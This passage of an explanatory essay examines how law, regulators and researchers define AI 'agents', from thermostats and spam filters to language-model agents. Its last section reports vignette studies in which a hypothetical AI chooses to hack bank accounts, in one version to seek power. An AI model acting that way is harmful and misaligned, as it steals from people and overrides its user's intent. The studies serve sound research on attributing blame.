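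The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, has worked on similar rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. These rules would also attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it. This approach works equally well for a bidding program that follows a price limit and a language-model agent that picks the product.

### Why no software is an agent at common law

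The rules of agency come from the common law, which judges developed case by case, and the American Law Institute summarised them in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agency relationship arises when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. For example, a woman who asks her brother to sell her car makes him her agent if he agrees.

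Software fails the *Restatement*'s test for agency because it is not a person and can't consent. The Institute says in its commentary that a computer program can't be an agent at common law and is an instrument of whoever uses it. The rule applies however sophisticated the software is, so it excludes both a thermostat and the most capable language-model agent. The automatic bidder is an electronic agent under the 1999 Act but not an agent under the *Restatement*.

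An agent's duties show why the law requires the agent to be a person. An agent owes the principal loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests before his own. He must also take reasonable care, stay within his authority, pass on what he learns and keep the principal's property separate. An agent who breaks these duties may have to pay damages, and that threat can influence a person but not a mail filter.

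Authority is a particular problem for software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who, at three in the afternoon, has to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Her employer picks up the phone before she can ask how to send it. She chooses a $150 courier, though others would have charged $100 or $75. She probably has authority to do this, because an agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal has agreed to. The matter is urgent, the courier is a common choice, and nobody has mentioned a budget.

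Suppose a client tells a human broker to sell her shares if the price falls to $36, and the only bid left is one cent. The broker would have little reason to believe she wanted him to take it. If he sold anyway, he might well have exceeded his authority, even though she hadn't named a minimum price. A stop-loss program has no beliefs about what the client wants, so a test based on the agent's reasonable beliefs can't be applied to it. If the program sells at one cent, in practice the client bears the loss unless the exchange cancels the trade.

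A company, unlike its software, is a person in law and can be an agent. So if anyone represents Rosa in the auction, it is eBay, not its bidding program, even though eBay also bids for Tom. Whether a provider owes its users a duty of loyalty depends largely on what they have agreed, and few providers would willingly accept that duty in their terms of service.

### Agency law as a guide

Some legal scholars think the common law of agency is useful for software even though software can't be an agent under it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines this law with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which explains what can go wrong when one person delegates work to another. The paper is about AI agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

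Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling things online. The user doesn't say which websites the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may hand part of the work to another agent. People who hire human agents have faced these questions for centuries. Kolt groups them under four headings: information asymmetry (the agent knows things the principal doesn't), authority, loyalty and delegation.

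Principals usually control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them and taking them to court. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with software that works extremely fast, at great scale, and for reasons nobody can interpret. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal arrangements, including rules about who is liable.

Most of his questions hardly arise for the simpler systems. eBay's bidder can't exceed its authority unless it has a bug, because its instructions cover every case, and it can't delegate anything. Information asymmetry does arise, since mail users don't know their filter's threshold. Loyalty also arises, but as a question about Google, which sets the threshold and, unlike the filter, has interests of its own that it could put before the user's.

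Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has gone further than Kolt, calling on people "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense" when they talk about software. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, reply that this is a mistake. They say that computer scientists use "agent" to mean a tool that extends what a person can do, whereas in law an agent extends the principal's legal personality.

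Critics raise three main objections to applying agency law directly to software. First, software can't consent to a relationship. Second, penalties won't deter it, because it doesn't fear liability. Third, agency law also protects the people an agent deals with, partly by letting them hold the agent to a contract if he didn't reveal that he was acting for someone else. A seller couldn't recover anything from a program this way, because it has no money.

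Desai and Riedl also worry that companies could hide behind their software. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he claimed it, the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected these arguments. The case doesn't depend on how advanced the chatbot was, because many chatbots only match keywords to prepared answers, which Desai and Riedl point out can also be wrong.

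Desai and Riedl are closer to Kolt than their criticism of him suggests. Both treat agency law as a list of problems to solve, and neither thinks its penalties will work on a program. They differ mainly about solutions. Desai and Riedl put more trust in ordinary engineering, especially in the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A user can tell an AI agent to buy blueberries at no more than $4 a pint, but the agent can't do it unless the shop's system accepts the order. The shop can limit what the agent does, whatever the user told it to do. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents to respect a duty of loyalty, which they say is missing from computer scientists' theory of agents.

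One approach separates bidding and stock-trading software from language-model agents. The older programs have a limited set of possible responses, even if there are too many to test, and engineers can examine the code to find an error. Language-model agents have no obvious limit to the actions they can generate. This division is reasonable for engineers, but courts have had difficulty even with the older programs. B2C2's software was deterministic, and five judges still disagreed on how to treat its trades.

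### Rules that only people wrote

The EU's AI Act, unlike contract law, regulates how companies build and sell systems, so it has to distinguish AI from other software. It defines "AI system" but not "agent". The central requirement is that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

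Under the EU AI Act, one spam filter can count as an AI system while another that does the same job does not. If an engineer writes a rule that sends any message with "FREE" in its subject line to the junk folder, that filter isn't an AI system, because a person defined the whole rule. A filter that learned from sorted mail which words suggest spam is an AI system, even if it treats "FREE" in exactly the same way. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system give a learned spam filter as an example.

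The word "solely" makes mixed systems difficult to classify. For example, people may write every rule in a points-based spam filter but have a computer set each rule's points using old mail. The filter then probably counts as AI, because people haven't defined everything that determines the result. It probably wouldn't count if an engineer had chosen the same numbers by hand.

The definition can also cover software that people write by hand. Recital 12 includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded, such as some expert systems. The Commission's guidelines, however, exclude some software that uses data, such as basic data processing and simple forecasts that just repeat a past average. They might therefore exclude a thermostat that starts the boiler 45 minutes early because the house has taken that long to warm up on average. Paul Graham's filter, which counted words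 and combined the results, wasn't enormously more complicated. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's courts can settle such cases.

Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after release but doesn't have to. A classifier that a company trains once and never updates therefore still qualifies as one, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test of agency.

Whether a person reviews each action doesn't determine how the law classes software. Rosa's bidding program acts without review and is an electronic agent under American law, but it is probably not an AI system under European law because it follows rules that people wrote. A learned filter that only labels messages and leaves every decision to the reader is an AI system under European law, though it may never initiate anything.

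The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system matters little for spam filters, because the European Commission gives them as a standard example of minimal-risk AI and the Act imposes few duties on such systems. The definition matters much more for software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Such software can fall under the Act's strict requirements if it learns its rules from data, but may not if people wrote the rules by hand.

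### The British regulators' wider net

UK regulators have described AI agents more broadly, at least to begin with. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. They say it isn't a statement of policy. They mainly consider whether the technology enables a service to take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. They don't require a language model, and they include "the full range of algorithmic systems", such as recommender systems. They also say the models at an agent's core may be rule-based.

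A spam filter that moves mail seems to fit that description, whether it learned its rules or an engineer wrote them. But the regulators also say that agents work in an autonomous loop of planning and acting to complete tasks with several steps. They list reasoning and planning, the use of other software, and memory as the three main capabilities of an agent's technical core. A filter that handles each message separately does not plan. So the regulators' account can include a rule-based system, but apparently only if its rules let it plan.

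The regulators' five levels of autonomy run from a "tool", which does only what the user asks at that moment, to an "autonomous actor", which is still largely theoretical. The spam filter doesn't fit even the lowest level well, because it acts all day without being asked. eBay's bidder looks more like the third level, the "operator", which handles a limited job from start to finish once the user authorises it, monitors progress and reports back. But it can't plan a few steps and propose what to do next, as the regulators expect of the second level, the "assistant".

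The regulators don't need to decide whether software counts as an agent to enforce the law. They agree that AI agents are covered by existing rules, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition, and that a system's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses it. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the bank is responsible whether the program used planning or a lookup table.

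## The systems compared on yes-or-no tests and graded scales

Courts and regulators seldom need to decide whether a program is an agent, but researchers who want to can use several yes-or-no tests, which often disagree. The table applies six of them to eight systems. An asterisk marks a verdict that a test's authors gave on that kind of system, and the other verdicts come from applying the test's wording. "Doubtful" means that neither the wording nor what providers have published settles the question. The rule-based screener only checks phone numbers against a list, and the execution algorithm is the one that ran on 6 May 2010.

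| System | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Franklin and Graesser | Floridi and Sanders | Kenton and colleagues | Bent | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | Yes, with its boiler | Yes* | No | No* | No | No* |
| Frozen spam filter | No | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
| Filter retrained on user reports | Partly | Yes | Yes* | No | No | No |
| Rule-based call screener | No | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
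| Conversational call screener | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Automatic bidder | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Execution algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes* | Yes* |

Only six of the 48 verdicts have an asterisk, so most of the table is open to argument. Every verdict is about whether a system acts in pursuit of a goal, not whether it represents anybody. Russell and Norvig's definition is left out because every system in the table meets it.

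The thermostat, the automatic bidder and the execution algorithm get the same result on each test, even though the thermostat heats a flat and the execution algorithm sold $4.1 billion of futures. Each system responds to a gap between the current state and a target, and its response changes what it measures next, so all three pass the tests of 1943 and 1996. They fail the later tests, which also require learning, sensitivity to the effects of one's actions, planning or weighing, because they have none of these.

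The results differ for the retrained filter. It passes Floridi and Sanders's test, at least for an observer who can't read its code, because users' reports change how it sorts mail. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it learns from labels, not from the results of its sorting. If a fault sent everything marked as spam to the inbox and everything else to the junk folder, users would report the spam they saw. Those reports would raise the filter's spam scores for such messages, so it would keep marking them as spam and they would keep arriving in the inbox.

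The frozen filter and the rule-based screener come closest to failing every test. When a frozen filter bins a message, that doesn't normally change the next one it receives, so it seems to fail Franklin and Graesser's test, although they counted email filters among software agents.

The conversational screener has the most "doubtful" verdicts, partly because no provider has explained how its screener judges urgency. It is also unclear under Bent's test whether asking a question, listening to the answer and booking a callback amounts to a plan. The language-model agent is the only system with neither a "no" nor a "doubtful", but it passes Kenton and colleagues' test only when it notices the effects of its earlier actions and changes course.

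### Four scales from zero to five

Dennett's intentional stance and Chan and colleagues' four properties aren't in the table because they make agency a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do the same with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They drew these mainly from features shared by seven computer science definitions. They adapted their scale for autonomy, which means acting without outside direction or control, from one that engineers use for self-driving cars.

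| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
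| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

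Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system that only observes scores 0. A system with constrained impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts directly on physical objects. Intermediate impact adds one point to these scores, and comprehensive impact adds two.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, including two older language models:

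| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In these profiles, Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions but lower on generality, so ranking the systems by how agentic they are requires deciding how much each dimension counts.

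The efficacy scale has no obvious place for most consumer software. An execution algorithm trades in a real market, so its environment isn't simulated. Its orders don't need a person to carry them out, so the environment isn't mediated by people either. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a physical environment as one that contains tangible objects, and a futures contract isn't tangible. A spam filter that moves messages is hard to place for the same reason.

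### The vacuum cleaner and the trading system

Bent grades systems that meet her minimum requirements on five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level:

- environmental interaction: from a fixed set of actions to new combinations of actions and tools in unfamiliar surroundings;
- goal-directed behaviour: from one adaptable goal in a narrow field to abstract goals that the system forms itself;
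- temporal coherence: from remembering recent settings to combining several layers of long-term memory;
- learning and adaptation: from periodic retraining to continuous learning that carries over to new situations;
- autonomy: from prepared responses to known errors to new solutions for errors that nobody foresaw.

She scores a standard robot vacuum cleaner as weakest on learning. It is at the threshold level for interaction, because it can sense and avoid obstacles but do little else with them, and for goals, because it only cleans. It reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores a map and remembers where its charging station is, and for autonomy, because it can recover from simple errors and return to the charger when its battery runs low.

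Bent's example of threshold autonomy is an automated trading system that works alone within strict parameters. If it detects unusual volatility or inconsistent data, it uses a prepared response, such as halting trades. B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin, a prepared response to an empty order book, shows that such responses can keep a program running without making its behaviour sensible. Bent scores the trading system only on autonomy, so the example doesn't classify it as an agent.

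The vacuum cleaner gets a higher grade for autonomy than the trading system, though both work without anyone's help, because Bent bases autonomy largely on how well a system copes with the unexpected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures freedom from outside control, so the trading system might score as high as the vacuum cleaner on it.

### A spam filter and a sell program in full

The retrained filter and the execution algorithm show how the two schemes apply to simple software. The numbers below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, and the words are Bent's. Neither system meets Bent's minimum requirements, but this comparison applies her scale to them anyway.

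| Dimension | Retrained filter | Execution algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, 0 to 5 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Efficacy, 0 to 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity, 0 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Generality, 0 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Threshold |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Temporal coherence | Threshold | Threshold |
| Learning and adaptation | Threshold | Below threshold |
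| Autonomy, three levels | Unclear | Below threshold |

Each system does one automated task, which matches level 1 of the numerical autonomy scale. But AlphaGo also does only one task, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at level 3 because it chooses its moves without oversight and needs people mainly to start and end games and handle technical problems. By that standard, the filter and the algorithm also belong at level 3. The scale seems to mix how many tasks a system does, which generality already covers, with how independently it does them.

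The efficacy score depends on whether an inbox or a market is more like a mediated environment or a physical one. Each system's impact is scored here as constrained, which was a reasonable estimate before the crash of 6 May. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the scores to be estimated in advance, so the crash wouldn't retroactively raise the algorithm's score for that day, though someone might score the next such program higher because of it.

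The algorithm gets a 2 for goal complexity because it completes one sale through a long series of orders, although every order follows the same rule. The filter deals with each message directly. On the three-level scales, the filter's retraining matches Bent's example of threshold learning, while the algorithm learns nothing. The algorithm also falls short of her trading example because, according to the regulators, it had no prepared response to a falling price. Mail providers don't publish how their filters handle faults, so the filter's autonomy is unclear.

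### What one could measure

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, try to replace some of this judgement with measurement. They collected existing measures for the same five dimensions and created a public catalogue of them, the Agent Compendium. Several of the measures don't require a language model. One for navigation gives credit for reaching a destination, and more credit for taking a short route:

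score = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trips. For each trip, S is 1 if the system arrives and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the system took. Suppose a robot vacuum makes three trips back to its charger. It takes the shortest route on the first trip, takes a route twice as long as necessary on the second, and gets stuck on the third. Its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5.

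Measures of tool use fit simple software less well. The Tool Dexterity Index adds 1 point each time a system uses a tool in the best way, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A language-model agent that uses the right tool seven times out of ten, ignores a better one twice and misuses one once scores 0.5. eBay's automatic bidder has only one tool, so the penalty for ignoring a better one can't apply to it.

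Another benchmark in the catalogue counts a response as correct if the system calls the right tools with the right settings when it needs them, and calls none when it doesn't. This benchmark can be applied to a spam filter if moving a message to junk counts as a tool call, but it would then measure only the share of mail that the filter sorts correctly, and a more accurate filter isn't more of an agent for that reason. Lassiter and Bent make a similar objection to an existing leaderboard, because its benchmarks test particular skills and not the components of their dimensions.

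Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest "empowerment", a measure that suits simple systems better. It is how far a system's actions can influence what it senses later, on a scale from 0 to 1. A frozen spam filter would score close to 0, since its sorting hardly affects the mail that arrives. A thermostat could score fairly high, because it senses only the temperature, which it helps to control. Empowerment quantifies something close to Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system affect its own future input, but a thermostat's high score would be little evidence of how complex its goal is.

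They also suggest judging a goal's complexity by how long people would need for the same task. This would overrate the execution algorithm. The fund company's earlier sale, done partly by hand, took hours, but a program can do the same work by repeating a trivial rule.

### Where inventories draw the line

Researchers who compile lists of agents have to decide what to include, whatever they think about degrees. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, considered 95 candidates and included 30. They don't choose between existing definitions or offer a new one, but they require four properties:

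- autonomy: the system can make consequential decisions without continuous input, and is at least at the level where user and agent plan and work together;
- goal complexity: it can take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own;
- environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them;
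- generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product must also be publicly available, usable without programming skills and capable of general-purpose work. It must be important in at least one way, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more. The importance criteria have nothing to do with agency, so a system's absence from the list isn't evidence that it isn't an agent.

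Only the language-model agent in the first table passes. A spam filter already works with its user as a mere observer, so autonomy isn't the main obstacle. An execution algorithm can place thousands of orders, far more than three tool calls, but it doesn't choose its tools or take on new tasks. A conversational screener might meet the first three requirements and still fail on generality. Staufer and colleagues also exclude much more capable software, such as agents that only write code or analyse legal documents, for being too specialised.

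Some business agents in the index start work when an email arrives, without human involvement, as a spam filter does. They differ from a spam filter in what they can do next, because a company can set them up for many kinds of task.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), a study of 22 agentic systems, uses a less demanding test. A system must be publicly available and interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or carry out actions. The test doesn't require generality, so a conversational call screener could qualify once its provider released it to the public.

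### A threshold or a matter of degree

The case for a threshold starts from the complaint that the word "agent" can't distinguish between systems if it covers all of them. Bent describes two papers from the same AI conference that both study "agents". In one, several language models work together on medical decisions, and in the other, programs learn games such as hide and seek by trial and error. A benchmark for one kind of system may be useless for the other. Company definitions differ as much. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which a spam filter arguably meets. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own work and use of tools, and no spam filter in the table has one.

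Rules also need a cut-off, because a company has to know whether a duty applies to its product. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and concluded that a poor definition could lead policymakers to the wrong approach.

People who think agency comes in degrees can reply that a rule needs a cut-off but can have one without defining "agent". A fairground can require riders to be at least 1.2 metres tall without deciding who counts as tall. A law could likewise require a stop button on any program that spends more than a certain amount without approval, whether or not the program plans. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI that describes features agents usually share, while acknowledging that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent".

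The argument for treating agency as a matter of degree is that systems change gradually. A developer can add memory to a language model, then a search tool, then permission to make purchases, and no single addition obviously turns it into an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators will apply the same standards to very different systems, burdening harmless ones and neglecting dangerous ones. Bent concedes that two systems with similar designs can fall on different sides of her threshold because of details in how developers built and deployed them.

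Supporters of a threshold can answer that a scale also needs a minimum requirement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that an agent must have a goal and be able to influence its environment. They apply the second condition inconsistently, because their efficacy scale describes an "AI agent" that can only observe. Using four scales also makes comparison harder for a buyer or a judge, who may want a single answer.

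Bent answers the objection that a stricter definition would discourage research on unusual systems by arguing that her graded dimensions leave room for variety. She accepts that nobody can force researchers to adopt her terms, and offers them as a tool people may find useful. Bent, Ferreira, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel all combine a minimum requirement with degrees above it, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set a much lower minimum. They therefore disagree mostly about where the minimum should be. If it is low, a thermostat counts as an agent, and only the graded scales distinguish it from a language-model agent. A higher minimum makes the label more informative, but also makes disputes about borderline cases matter more.

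### Who caused the theft?

Ordinary people's judgements may also depend on how autonomous a system is. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this with short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. British and American participants each read one of three versions online. In the low-agency version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose the hacking. In the high-agency version, it decided on its own to seek power and stole the money for that purpose.

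Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and the user had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The average ratings were:

| AI agency | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The paper reports recruiting 159 people, but its final groups, of 52 to 56 each, add up to 162. The AI's causal rating rose when it chose the means, but didn't change significantly further when it also chose the goal. This looks more like a threshold than a steady increase, though three versions of one story can't establish a general pattern.

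The shift may not be due to autonomy alone. The user is a criminal in the low-agency story but has asked for nothing illegal in the medium one, so participants may have been responding to the user's guilt. Carro and Lagnado emphasise intention as well as autonomy. An experimenter could separate the effects of intention and autonomy by keeping the user's request innocent and varying only whether the user or the AI chose a method that turned out to be harmful.

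In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI told a human to make money without saying how, and the human chose to hack accounts. Participants rated the human as more of a cause (about 92) than the AI that had made the same choice (79.5).

The bidder and the execution algorithm resemble the low-agency AI, because people fixed their methods in advance. But those people were often engineers at the provider, not users. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to the story, participants rated the developer a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People who lose mail because of a spam filter's hidden threshold might similarly blame the provider more than themselves.

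Another study divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78.4 to 68.7). But the tool also took the last step before the money disappeared, so this result doesn't show that the word "agentic" made the difference. Participants never had to say whether anything was an agent. To test the label, researchers would have to give two groups the same story, calling the software an "agent" in one version and a "program" in the other.
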